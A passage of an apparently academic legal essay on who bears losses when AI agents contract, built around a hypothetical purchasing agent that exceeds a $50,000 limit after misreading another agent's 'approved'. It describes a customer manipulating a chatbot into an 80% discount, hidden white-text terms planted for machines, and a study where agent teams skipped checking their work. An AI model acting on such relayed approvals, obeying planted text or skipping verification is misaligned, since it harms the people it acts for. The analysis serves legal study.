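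The majority thought Mance's test was artificial. The traders had chosen to let algorithms trade for them and had not bargained for a final review of each deal. Hindsight is also a danger, because a large loss can look like an obvious error afterward. Mance's test reduces this danger by covering only errors that a reasonable trader would recognize at once. A price 250 times the market rate clearly qualifies. An order for 5,000 ordinary valves at the ordinary price might not, so the manufacturer could lose under both tests.

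Neither test can move unchanged from mistake to apparent authority, because a missing belief has opposite effects under the two rules. B2C2 kept its trades because nobody on its side knew about the mistake. A seller relying on apparent authority needs a belief to win, so it would lose if a court looked only for actual beliefs and found none. No fully automated business could then use the rule, which is a good reason to prefer the objective standard.

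Mance asked in passing whether the exchange could have had ostensible (apparent) authority to bind Pulsar to a sale of bitcoin that Pulsar didn't own, though nobody had argued the point. The argument would have been difficult for B2C2 to make. Trading was anonymous until a trade was complete, so B2C2's software had no information about Pulsar on which to base a belief.

### When the program is a language model

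The Singapore Court of Appeal limited the programmer test to deterministic programs. It described B2C2's software as always giving the same output for the same input, and as unable to develop its own responses to new conditions. A developer can make a language model nearly as consistent by switching off the random sampling that varies its answers. The main obstacle to applying the test to a language model is that the model can develop its own responses. A judge could ask Boonen why he chose the number 10, but nobody chose what the purchasing agent would do on reading the word "approved". Its response came from the model's training and a few lines of instructions from the manufacturer.

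It is also hard to say who the programmer is. The model's developers knew nothing about the valves, while the employee who wrote the purchasing agent's instructions knew about them but not how the model would interpret an unexpected message. The majority also considered the knowledge of whoever was running the algorithm, which could include an employee who saw the purchasing agent misread approvals in May and left it running in June.

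In *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, Cheong and Zou (2025) think the decision avoided the harder problem of systems whose behavior is only loosely connected to what a programmer intended. They also report proposals from two other scholars. Harsimar Dhanoa would look at what the contracting party knew, particularly when it chose an off-the-shelf program. Vincent Ooi would make the party that deploys the software bear the risk of its failures, unless the other side would be unreasonably exploiting an obvious mistake.

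Ooi's proposal would work for the valve order without anyone studying how the purchasing agent works internally. The manufacturer would bear the risk of its agent's error unless the error was obvious from the order.

### What should make a machine stop?

A third party who ignores a reason for doubt can't claim a reasonable belief. The duty to inquire is modest, because parties to an ordinary sale don't have to protect each other from bad bargains. But some warning signs are so easy for software to check that a seller would have trouble explaining why it didn't check them.

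An abnormal price or quantity is the most obvious warning sign. The seller's system already holds the manufacturer's earlier orders, so it can easily compare a new order with them. It should also add recent orders together. If the purchasing agent sends ten orders for 500 valves each within a minute, each order looks normal on its own, but a clerk would surely have called the manufacturer by the third or fourth.

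A missing credential matters if the seller normally gets one. A missing signature means little if the customer has never signed its orders, but if the customer has signed every large order for two years, the seller should hold an unsigned one until someone explains why the signature is missing.

A limit that the manufacturer has stated to the seller is even clearer. If the limit is in a signed mandate, checking the signature without checking the amount is not enough. Mance described a similar error in a Canadian case, *First City Capital*. A buyer who suspected a mistake checked that the junior employee it was dealing with had authority, but didn't ask that employee's superior about the deal itself, which might have exposed the problem.

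Courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately ignores obvious facts as knowing them. A program can't deliberately ignore facts in the ordinary sense, but its deployer can. For example, a seller that turned off quantity alerts because they kept delaying profitable orders would struggle to claim that it had noticed nothing.

The table assumes that the manufacturer has told the seller to accept orders from its system and usually buys about 500 valves a month at $40 each. The seller doesn't know about the $50,000 limit.

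| Order | Total price | Supply at the usual rate | Can the seller reasonably rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 valves | $20,000 | 1 month | Yes |
| 1,500 valves | $60,000 | 3 months | Yes, although it exceeds the private limit |
| 5,000 valves | $200,000 | 10 months | Doubtful without confirmation, unless the manufacturer has stocked up like this before |
| 50,000 valves | $2 million | More than 8 years | No, unless a person at the manufacturer confirms it |

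Reliance probably becomes unreasonable somewhere between 1,500 and 5,000 valves, and a judge could reasonably draw the line at several points in that range. A new seller has no order history to compare with, so it could probably rely on the order for 5,000. The seller who knows the customer best therefore has the weaker case, which is odd, but that seller also had the best chance of catching the error. If the manufacturer had told the seller about its limit, the line would fall at exactly 1,250 valves, because one more would exceed the limit by $40.

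If the price were strange enough, the quantity would not matter. At the price ratio in the Singapore trades, each $40 valve would cost $10,000, and no seller could reasonably think that the manufacturer meant to pay that for even one.

The manufacturer also relied on a machine when its purchasing agent acted on the forecasting agent's message. Its reliance was much less reasonable than the seller's because it had set the $50,000 limit itself. Ayres and Balkin argued in 2024 that people who use a language model's output should take reasonable steps to verify it, though they expected this duty to shrink for models that rarely make things up. But a more reliable forecasting agent would still have no power over the manufacturer's budget.

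### When is a bot's input notice to its deployer?

A seller must consider facts it has notice of, and its AI agent may read thousands of pages that no employee sees. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal has notice of what its agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. If a customer tells a sales clerk that its large orders need a signature, the clerk's employer has notice even if the clerk tells nobody. Because software isn't an agent in law, a court could apply this rule to an AI agent only by analogy.

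Section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act solves part of the problem. A company receives an electronic record when the record enters the system the company uses for such records, in a form the system can process, even if no individual knows it has arrived. But receiving a record doesn't necessarily give the company notice of everything in it. Under section 1-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, an organization has notice of information once it would have reached the person handling the transaction if the organization had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and following them.

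Suppose the manufacturer writes to the seller's order address in March to announce its $50,000 limit. In September the seller's sales agent, which keeps no memory between conversations, accepts the order for 5,000 valves. The seller should count as having notice, because it chose a system that doesn't store what customers tell it. The result should be the same if one of the seller's programs read the limit in a mandate and didn't pass it to the program that accepted the order.

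An agent that reads every word of a document should not always be treated as having notice of everything in it, though. Suppose a buyer puts the sentence "orders from this system are not binding" in white text on page 212 of an attachment. A language model may well process that sentence, but a reasonable clerk would never find it. If it counted as notice, companies would start hiding terms where only machines would find them. A limit in the standard field of a payment mandate should count as notice, because software for accepting orders should check that field even though hardly any person does.

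The same test can work against the manufacturer. Suppose the provider defines "approved" in its documentation as meaning only that a forecast passed the provider's quality checks, and the manufacturer's developers used that documentation when they connected the service. The manufacturer would then have notice that the message did not concern its budget, however the purchasing agent interpreted it.

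### Are the developers' rules evidence of good practice?

Courts often look to an industry's customs when deciding what was reasonable, but commerce between AI agents is too new to have many. AI developers' rules for their own models are among the few written standards for how one agent should treat another's message.

OpenAI's Model Spec has treated instructions in tool outputs as only information since its first version in 2024, which the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its real-world effects. A purchasing agent could therefore pick a delivery date without asking, but should be much more careful about committing $200,000.

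Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, if another AI agent relays an approval that it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information. The forecasting agent's message would not have been enough to lift the $50,000 limit under either company's rules.

There is a reasonable argument for using these documents as evidence. They are public, and they come from the companies that know most about how the models fail. Competitors have arrived at similar rules, and following them takes little effort. If the manufacturer's developers had put the forecasting agent's messages where the model expects its user's instructions, they would have defeated a safeguard that the model's own developer had published.

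The argument against is that the companies wrote these rules to keep models under control, not to decide who should pay for unwanted valves. The rules are also addressed to models, and a small manufacturer may never have heard of them. A developer can change them when it likes. thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that a revision moved all of OpenAI's rules into the chain of command, so whoever is at the top can change the others. An industry's custom can also be too lax. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge in the phonograph case, found tugboats unseaworthy for lacking working radios, although most tug owners didn't supply them.

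The rules also describe how models should behave, and Zhu and colleagues' tests with invalid proofs of authorization showed that models don't always behave that way. So the documents are better evidence against a deployer that ignored them than for a seller who assumed that the buyer's agent had obeyed them.

### More agents, less checking

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, give a reason to doubt that a seller is safer when several of the manufacturer's agents have handled an order before it goes out. They compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient,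 but no program could do both.

The single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager divided it among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. Each model did the task about 30 times in each setup. Programs written by teams usually caught fewer sepsis cases:

| Model | Drop in share of cases caught, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points |
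| Opus 4.7 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviors, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviors accounted for 84% of the original difference. This does not prove that the behaviors caused the difference, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them at random.

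The second task was a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model, but the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the overall difference, which was not statistically significant. Reduced checking therefore seems to explain much of the problem in the first task but little of it in the second.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any agent's work, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team.

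All the agents in these experiments worked for one deployer, so the results apply more to what happens inside the manufacturer than to dealings between companies. They still affect how far a seller can rely on a confirmation. If the seller queries the order for 5,000 valves and another of the manufacturer's agents replies "confirmed", that agent may have assumed somebody else had checked the quantity. The reply would be more reliable if the manufacturer had told its suppliers which person or program is responsible for checking large orders, and the reply came from that person or program.

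## Does a deployer ratify by letting the result stand?

Even if the seller can't show that the purchasing agent had actual or apparent authority to order 5,000 valves, the seller could still win because of what the manufacturer did next. Rasmusen's *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2004) describes a flour salesman who promises a customer eggs without permission. The next day, his employer approves the deal. Lawyers call this approval ratification, and it binds the employer as if the salesman had had permission from the start.

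Companies rarely approve a mistake openly. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris studies fifteen Supreme Court cases and concludes that a principal who knows the material facts can also ratify an act by trying to take advantage of it or by waiting too long to object. A manufacturer that keeps 5,000 valves for a month and uses some of them may have done both. But its software may have acknowledged the order, recorded the delivery and paid the invoice before any employee looked at the transaction.

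### The steps

Under section 4.03 of the Restatement, a person can ratify an act only if the actor acted, or claimed to act, on that person's behalf. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a marketing firm called AC Referral sent illegal text messages advertising loans. A recipient sued three payday lenders, arguing that they had ratified the texts by accepting the resulting customers. AC Referral had never heard of the lenders or claimed to act for them, so the lenders could not have ratified the texts. The same could easily happen in a long chain of AI agents, where a program's deployer may not know who ultimately benefits from its output.

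The principal must also have existed when the agent acted. A start-up can't ratify an order that its founder's AI agent placed before the company was formed. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, explains that the company may be able to adopt such a contract, but the adoption takes effect only from the day it happens.

The next step is assent, which the principal can state or show by acting in a way that makes sense only if it has accepted the deal. Silence is sometimes enough. In one of Kleinberger's examples, a janitor with no power to hire anyone offers Felix a job as resident manager. The landlord hears about the offer and learns that Felix is about to quit his current job, but says nothing. When Felix quits, the landlord has ratified the offer.

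DeMott notes in *Ratification* that American, English and French law all recognize a ratification that the principal never communicated to the other party. The other party might prove it from the principal's internal records. If a manager at the manufacturer typed "too many, but keep them" into the stock system, the seller could use that note as evidence.

Timing matters because ratification works like an option. The manufacturer could accept the order if the price of valves rose to $48 and disown it if the price fell to $30. Section 4.05 limits this advantage. A ratification has no effect once the third party has said it is withdrawing, and the third party can also escape if circumstances have changed so much that holding it to the deal would be unfair. In the standard example, someone sells a house without the owner's authority, the house burns down the next day, and the owner can't then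 ratify the sale to make the buyer pay.

An American seller with doubts about an order can therefore cancel it before the buyer ratifies. DeMott reports that an English seller has no such right. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of international contract rules, the third party can set a reasonable deadline after which the principal can no longer ratify. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* collects decisions on the Principles.

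Section 4.07 bars a principal from accepting only part of a transaction. The manufacturer can't ratify the purchase of the 500 valves it needs and reject the other 4,500. If its agent got a discount by falsely promising monthly orders, ratifying the purchase also makes the manufacturer responsible for that false promise.

### When another program says yes

On the day of the order, the seller's system sends a confirmation, and another of the manufacturer's programs replies "order acknowledged". This reply arguably ratifies the order. Courts judge assent by its outward appearance, and if two programs can form a contract that nobody has read, perhaps a third can ratify one.

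The argument is weak for an ordinary acknowledgement. If the purchasing agent had no power to commit $200,000, a program that sends receipts surely had none either. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* also requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of all relevant events, which is hard to find in an automatic reply.

Another problem with automatic payment is that ratification means accepting an earlier act, but the manufacturer's staff wrote the rule "pay every invoice that matches an order" before this order existed. The rule might help to show that the manufacturer gave the purchasing agent authority in advance, but not that anyone later chose to accept 5,000 valves. A stock entry doesn't show that either, because it records only that the valves arrived.

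The result could be different for a program whose job is to make the decision. Suppose the purchasing director has given an approvals program the power to keep or cancel any over-limit order up to $250,000. If the program compares the valve order with the budget and keeps it, the manufacturer has a much weaker argument that nobody with authority approved the order. A court using the Ninth Circuit's wording might still require a human decision.

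A seller that shipped because of an automatic reply could also rely on section 4.08. Under that section, a company that appears to have ratified may be unable to deny ratification if the other party reasonably relied on the appearance and was harmed as a result. The wording of the reply would matter, since most clerks would read "order acknowledged" as a receipt, while "order reviewed and approved" sounds like a decision.

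### Unread records and repeated payments

The closest precedent for a company that pays bills without reviewing them is the D.C. Circuit's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc.* (2004). Kathy Moore, an accounting manager at an architecture firm, had American Express add her to the firm's corporate account without the firm's knowledge. Over about ten months she charged $134,810.40 to the card, all but $1,555.51 of it unauthorized. American Express sent ten monthly statements listing her name and charges. Moore handled both approvals and payments, so she paid the bills herself with thirteen company checks.

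The court held that the firm's failure to read the statements did not give Moore apparent authority. American Express could not infer anything from silence alone, since the firm might never have received the statements. But the firm did give her apparent authority by repeatedly paying in full, which led American Express to believe that the firm accepted her charges. The court sent the case back for a decision on how many payments were enough to create that authority.

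The Second Circuit had been stricter in an earlier case with nearly identical facts, holding that the failure to examine the statements was enough by itself. In a more extreme example described by Kleinberger, Francis Azur's assistant misappropriated over $1 million through a Chase credit card over seven years. The Third Circuit held that the continuous payments had given her apparent authority.

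These cases concern apparent authority, so they apply to the valves only by analogy. They suggest that a manufacturer whose software pays for one oversized order after another will have trouble disowning the next one, even if nobody there looked at the invoices. They don't help with the first oversized order, because the seller accepted it before receiving any payment. The D.C. Circuit also relied on a federal statute that puts most of the risk of card fraud on the card company, and no statute puts a similar risk on a valve seller.

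A log that no one reads is even weaker evidence than an unread statement. American Express sent its statements to the firm, but the seller never sees the manufacturer's logs and so can't have relied on the manufacturer's reading them. Logs matter when they show that someone did look. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, an analysis by the law firm Venable, points out that AI systems record their prompts, outputs and decisions in enough detail for a court to reconstruct them later. An entry showing that the purchasing director opened an over-limit alert at 9:14 would be hard to explain away.

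### Choosing not to know

Under section 4.06, a principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts isn't bound if they were unaware that they lacked that knowledge. Kleinberger explains that many courts treat knowledge as a condition of ratification, so the party relying on the ratification has to prove that the principal knew the material facts.

The exception is for a principal who knows it lacks the facts and ratifies anyway. In an illustration the Ninth Circuit repeated in *Kristensen*, a principal knows that its agent has bought a chandelier taken from an old building and accepts the purchase without inspecting the chandelier. If it turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal has taken that risk. A court can infer that a principal chose to take the risk if it knew facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but ratified without investigating.

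Knowing about an ordinary activity is not such a warning. One defendant in *Kristensen* had hired AC Referral and knew that it might advertise by text, but texting was a common marketing method and gave no reason to suspect illegal messages. Similarly, a deployer who knows that AI agents sometimes order the wrong quantity should not be treated as having knowingly accepted every wrong order.

A year later, in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit found stronger warnings. A company that owned student loans had left collection to a contractor, which hired debt collectors. The owner had found improper calls in its audits, but it kept accepting the money and didn't object when the contractor used the same collectors again. The majority held that a jury could find ratification through either actual knowledge or "willful ignorance". Judge Bybee, dissenting, saw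 no evidence that the owner knew about the particular illegal practice, and he pointed out that it had reported problems and asked for corrections. He thought the majority had imposed strict liability, which means liability without fault.

Bybee's objection matters for deployers because a company that audits its AI agents will find errors. If every error it found counted as notice of the next one, the company would be safer not looking. A better rule would depend on what the company did about a specific warning. If the manufacturer found two oversized valve orders in March, fixed the connection to the forecasting service and tested it, failing to notice a third in June would not show a choice to remain ignorant, but it would if the manufacturer had responded to the first two by just turning off the alert.

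### A hundred orders and one click

Many deployers have a person approve an AI agent's work in batches. If the approval comes before the orders go out, it gives the agent actual authority. If it comes afterward, it can only ratify the orders, and it must be clear what the person approved.

DeMott illustrates the need for clarity with *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case from 2008. A lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court refused to treat the payment as a clear ratification, because nothing the client signed stated that it would have that effect.

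Suppose the purchasing director opens a list of a hundred orders, including "5,000 valves, $200,000", and clicks "approve all" without scrolling down. Her approval should cover the valve order, because the list identified it and she knew she hadn't read the whole list. If the screen showed only "100 orders, all within limits", her approval shouldn't cover that order, because she had no reason to think she was missing anything.

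Stern and Greenwood write that a customer who has a chance to correct an AI agent's error but doesn't has arguably adopted the transaction. That is convincing if the customer opened the review page. If the notice went to an unread inbox, the customer's silence is no clearer than the architecture firm's silence about its card statements.

### The valve order, day by day

The table assumes that the purchasing agent had no actual or apparent authority, so the seller needs ratification. The seller spends $6,000 on packing and freight.

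| Day | What happens | Manufacturer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent places the order, and another program acknowledges it | Has not ratified | Has spent nothing and can withdraw |
| 10 | The valves arrive, and software records them as stock | Has not ratified | Has spent $6,000 and can still withdraw |
| 12 | A warehouse manager notices the 5,000 valves | Can still refuse them, but its silence now counts | Can withdraw, but doesn't know about the problem |
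| 14 | The factory uses 500 valves | Has probably ratified the whole order | Can no longer withdraw |
| 30 | The manufacturer objects | Is probably too late | Can claim $200,000 |

On day 12, the manufacturer needs to word its message carefully. If it offers to keep 500 valves only on condition that the seller takes back the rest, it has not ratified the order, and the two companies will have a contract for 500 if the seller agrees. If it writes "we accept the order but are returning 4,500", a court might hold it to all 5,000.

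The manufacturer could argue that the warehouse manager didn't know enough. She could see how many valves there were, but not that they had come from a forecasting error. She might have assumed that the factory was preparing for a large contract. Kleinberger explains that under the previous Restatement, most facts about whether a deal was desirable were not material, so the forecasting error might not matter. The current Restatement uses a vaguer test, which is whether a fact is relevant to the principal's consent. But the quantity was odd enough that the manager should have asked someone, and the company had two days to do so before the factory used any valves.

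If a court decided that the manufacturer still lacked the necessary knowledge on day 14, the seller could claim only the value of the 500 valves the manufacturer used, about $20,000, and the manufacturer would return the other 4,500. Ratification raises the seller's claim to $200,000. The seller's best evidence of later ratification would then be the manufacturer's silence from day 14 to day 30.

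Suppose that until day 20 another customer would have paid the seller $40 each for the 4,500 surplus valves. Returning them, at the same freight rate as the outward trip, would have cost $5,400. By day 30, that customer has bought elsewhere and the surplus sells for only $24 a valve, a loss of $72,000. An objection on day 12 would have saved $66,600, which is the $72,000 less the return freight. An objection on day 0 would have saved the full $72,000 and most of the outward freight.

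According to Rasmusen, one precaution a principal can take is to catch mistaken contracts before anyone spends money on them. He would generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. After day 12, that is plainly the manufacturer, because the seller doesn't know anything is wrong. The European Law Institute's draft terms fit the same reasoning, since some of them let a user escape a contract only by giving prompt notice.

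### If the order was the manufacturer's own act

Under the tool view, asking about ratification may seem unnecessary. Section 4.01 defines ratification as accepting an act "done by another", and a program is not another person. If the manufacturer itself ordered the valves through its software, it was bound on day 0 and had nothing to ratify.

This objection is correct for orders from the deployer's own system. But the manufacturer's later conduct still matters, because its remaining defense is mistake, and a party that discovers a mistake can lose the right to cancel by using the goods or waiting too long. Day 14 therefore puts the manufacturer at risk under either view. Venable notes that US courts have not directly decided how agency rules apply to AI agents, so a careful seller will argue ratification as a fallback.

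Ratification is still needed when the act was somebody else's. Suppose a stranger forges an order in the manufacturer's name and has the valves sent to the manufacturer's warehouse. The forged order does not bind the manufacturer at first, but the manufacturer could ratify it by using the valves after discovering the forgery. If the stranger had the valves sent elsewhere, the manufacturer would have no benefit to keep, and its silence would be weak evidence of ratification. The D.C. Circuit cites a case in which a cardholder did not ratify a stranger's charges by failing to object, having neither received notice of them nor paid them. If the stranger only planted the word "approved" for the purchasing agent to read, the resulting order is the manufacturer's own under the tool view, so there is nothing to ratify.

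A deployer can also ratify an act by an outside provider's program. If the forecasting provider's agent orders 5,000 valves in the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer can accept or reject the order, because the provider is a separate company that claimed to act for the manufacturer. If the agent buys the valves for the provider itself to resell, the manufacturer has nothing to ratify, just as the lenders had nothing to ratify in *Kristensen*.

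Ratification also matters when apparent authority doesn't cover an order. If the sourcing firm orders 8,000 valves instead of 5,000 from a seller that has never heard from the manufacturer, the seller can hold the manufacturer to the extra 3,000 only if the manufacturer ratifies the order.

In the last two cases, accepting the valves could also affect what the manufacturer can recover from the company that ordered them. A principal who ratifies normally gives up any claim against the agent for acting without authority. DeMott describes an exception under section 4.02, from a 1907 California case, for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. For example, if an agent lends the principal's money without permission and the borrower then goes bankrupt, the principal can claim the money in the bankruptcy without releasing the agent. A manufacturer that keeps surplus valves only because the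 seller refuses to take them back could argue for the same treatment, and should tell the provider or the sourcing firm so in writing.

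## Have courts held companies to what their software said or did?

Companies have blamed their computers in court since at least the early 1970s, mostly without success. Courts have relied on waiver, the ordinary rules for making contracts, and negligence to hold them responsible, and have rarely used apparent authority. Agency law has been most prominent in a discrimination case where the alleged agent is a software company.

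### A computer reinstates a policy

Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas let his State Farm car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent, and told Dame about the accident. Dame picked up the check at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

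By the following Monday, a claims adjuster and two superintendents at the regional office knew there was a problem. But the payment went into the computer as usual, and the computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed Bockhorst the notice on October 10 but didn't tell him until November 18 that the policy wouldn't cover the accident.

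State Farm asked a court to declare that it owed nothing after someone claimed more than $10,000 over the accident. It lost at trial and again on appeal, in the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), on the ground of waiver, which means deliberately giving up a known right. State Farm argued that a computer following its routine could not have deliberately given up anything. The court disagreed, and Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The court reasoned that State Farm's employees had known the facts before the notice went out, and that the company could have kept the payment out of the computer.

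The decision depended partly on agency law, which attributes employees' knowledge to their company. But the agents were the employees, and the court treated the computer as a machine. It never asked whether Bockhorst reasonably believed that the computer had authority to reinstate his policy.

The decision would help the valve seller only once someone at the manufacturer knew about the order. Nobody there knew on the day the purchasing agent sent it, so the manufacturer had not knowingly given up anything. Its position would be closer to State Farm's if the warehouse manager noticed the 5,000 valves and the company then said nothing for a month.

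### Policies that no underwriter read

Software Solutions Partners, an English company, ran a system that let brokers arrange insurance electronically. A broker could enter a customer's details and get a policy without anyone at the insurer reviewing the application.

The dispute was about value-added tax. According to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), the customs authority first ruled that the software could assess and accept risks on behalf of the insurers. In April 2004, the authority told the company that its services were not exempt after all. Insurance Times' *SSP loses exemption after HM Customs & Excise reverses decision* reports that the authority wanted up to £1 million. The company challenged the decision in the High Court.

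Later courts have used the case for its reasoning on contracts, in which the judge accepted that an automated system could conclude a binding insurance policy. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on it in *Quoine v B2C2* to explain how software had formed the trades on a cryptocurrency exchange, according to an article on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary.

Contract law can bind an insurer without relying on agency, even though the phrase "on behalf of the insurers" suggests agency. An insurer that programs a system to accept certain risks has decided in advance to insure the customers who present them. The system sold policies that the insurers wanted to sell, whereas the valve order exceeded the manufacturer's limit. The case therefore supports the seller's claim that two programs can make a contract, but offers little guidance on a program that exceeds its instructions.

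An automatic message also commits a company only to what the message means. Erdle (1997) discusses *Corinthian v. Lederle*, an American case in which a drug company's automated telephone system gave a buyer an order tracking number. The court held that the number only acknowledged the order, so the company had not accepted it. If the valve seller's system had sent only a tracking number, the manufacturer might still have been able to cancel.

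### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that a traveler could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling, but the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly there and C$845.38 to fly back, then applied for the reduced fare. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund.

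British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had no lawyer. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is Rivers's summary, though many accounts attribute the argument to the airline.

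The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it had made the statement negligently
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement
- the reliance had caused a loss

Rivers found all five. The airline owed a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, since a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

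He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02. (The damages appear to be $20 too low. Rivers added up the two tickets to $10 less than they cost, and made the reduced fare for the first flight $10 too high.)

The *Moffatt* decision binds no other court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools. But Air Canada's chatbot may have been pre-programmed too, so it is unclear whether the decision went even that far. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

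### Would apparent authority give the same result?

In *Moffatt*, Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", which is the tool view, and then asked whether the airline had been careless. He never mentioned apparent authority. Some commentary still treats *Moffatt* as an agency case. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, for example, describes it in a discussion of how courts are applying actual authority, apparent authority and ratification to AI.

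An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it had taken reasonable care, but reasonable care is no defense to a claim based on apparent authority. The restaurant owner has to pay for Tom's Burgundy no matter how carefully she chose and supervised him.

There is still a good argument for applying apparent authority. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, points to the branded interface and official customer service role that companies give their chatbots. Air Canada put a support chatbot on its own site, which led Moffatt to believe the chatbot could state the airline's refund rules. That belief was reasonable, for the reasons Rivers gave. But a court would need a way around the rule that software can't be an agent, perhaps through the words "other actor" in the Restatement.

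Negligence normally compensates for the loss that reliance caused, while apparent authority can give the claimant what the other side promised. In *Moffatt*, the amount would probably also have been about the same under either, because Rivers treated the promised fare of $380 as the market value of each flight.

Hinojosa's other example is less convincing. In early 2026, the owner of a small British business reported on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

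Hinojosa argues that businesses should honor their chatbots' promises, because they choose the system and can monitor it, while customers can't tell which promises the business has approved. She would also stop businesses from using boilerplate disclaimers to escape liability. But a clear notice beside the chat window that staff must confirm every discount would make it harder to believe the chatbot could approve one on its own. Even without a notice, the rejected code should have made the customer suspicious, whereas Moffatt's only comparable warning was the linked page.

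Legal guidance published since *Moffatt* is consistent with Rivers's view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to technology, published one on AI harms in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the taskforce considers liability more likely when a company presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts what it wrote, or publishes its output without adequate oversight. Presenting a chatbot this way is close to a manifestation in agency law, although the taskforce applies this factor to claims such as negligent misstatement.

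Frankfurt Kurnit reports that since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants there can no longer make the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada.

### When the software vendor is the alleged agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, agency law helps determine whom a job applicant can sue. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley claims that its tools discriminated against him when he applied to companies that used them. The federal discrimination laws he relies on apply mainly to employers, and he was not applying to work at Workday, but those laws define an employer to include its agents.

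In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. He had alleged that the employers handed over some of their traditional hiring work, such as rejecting applicants, to Workday. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim as a group. Neither ruling decided that Workday had discriminated against anyone, and neither awarded any money.

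In the Workday case, the employer's alleged agent is Workday itself, which can be an agent under the Restatement because it is a company. Frankfurt Kurnit blurs this point by saying the court reasoned that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

Unlike the valve seller, who wants to hold the principal liable, Mobley uses agency to try to hold the agent itself liable. Mobley's theory depends on a real delegation of work, so his claim would be the same if he had never heard of Workday when he applied.

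The theory could apply to the forecasting provider if the manufacturer had let the provider decide how many valves to buy. The provider would then resemble Workday, and a court might treat it as the manufacturer's agent for that decision. A provider that only sends forecasts for its customer to consider is much less like an agent.

### The user's permission and the website's refusal

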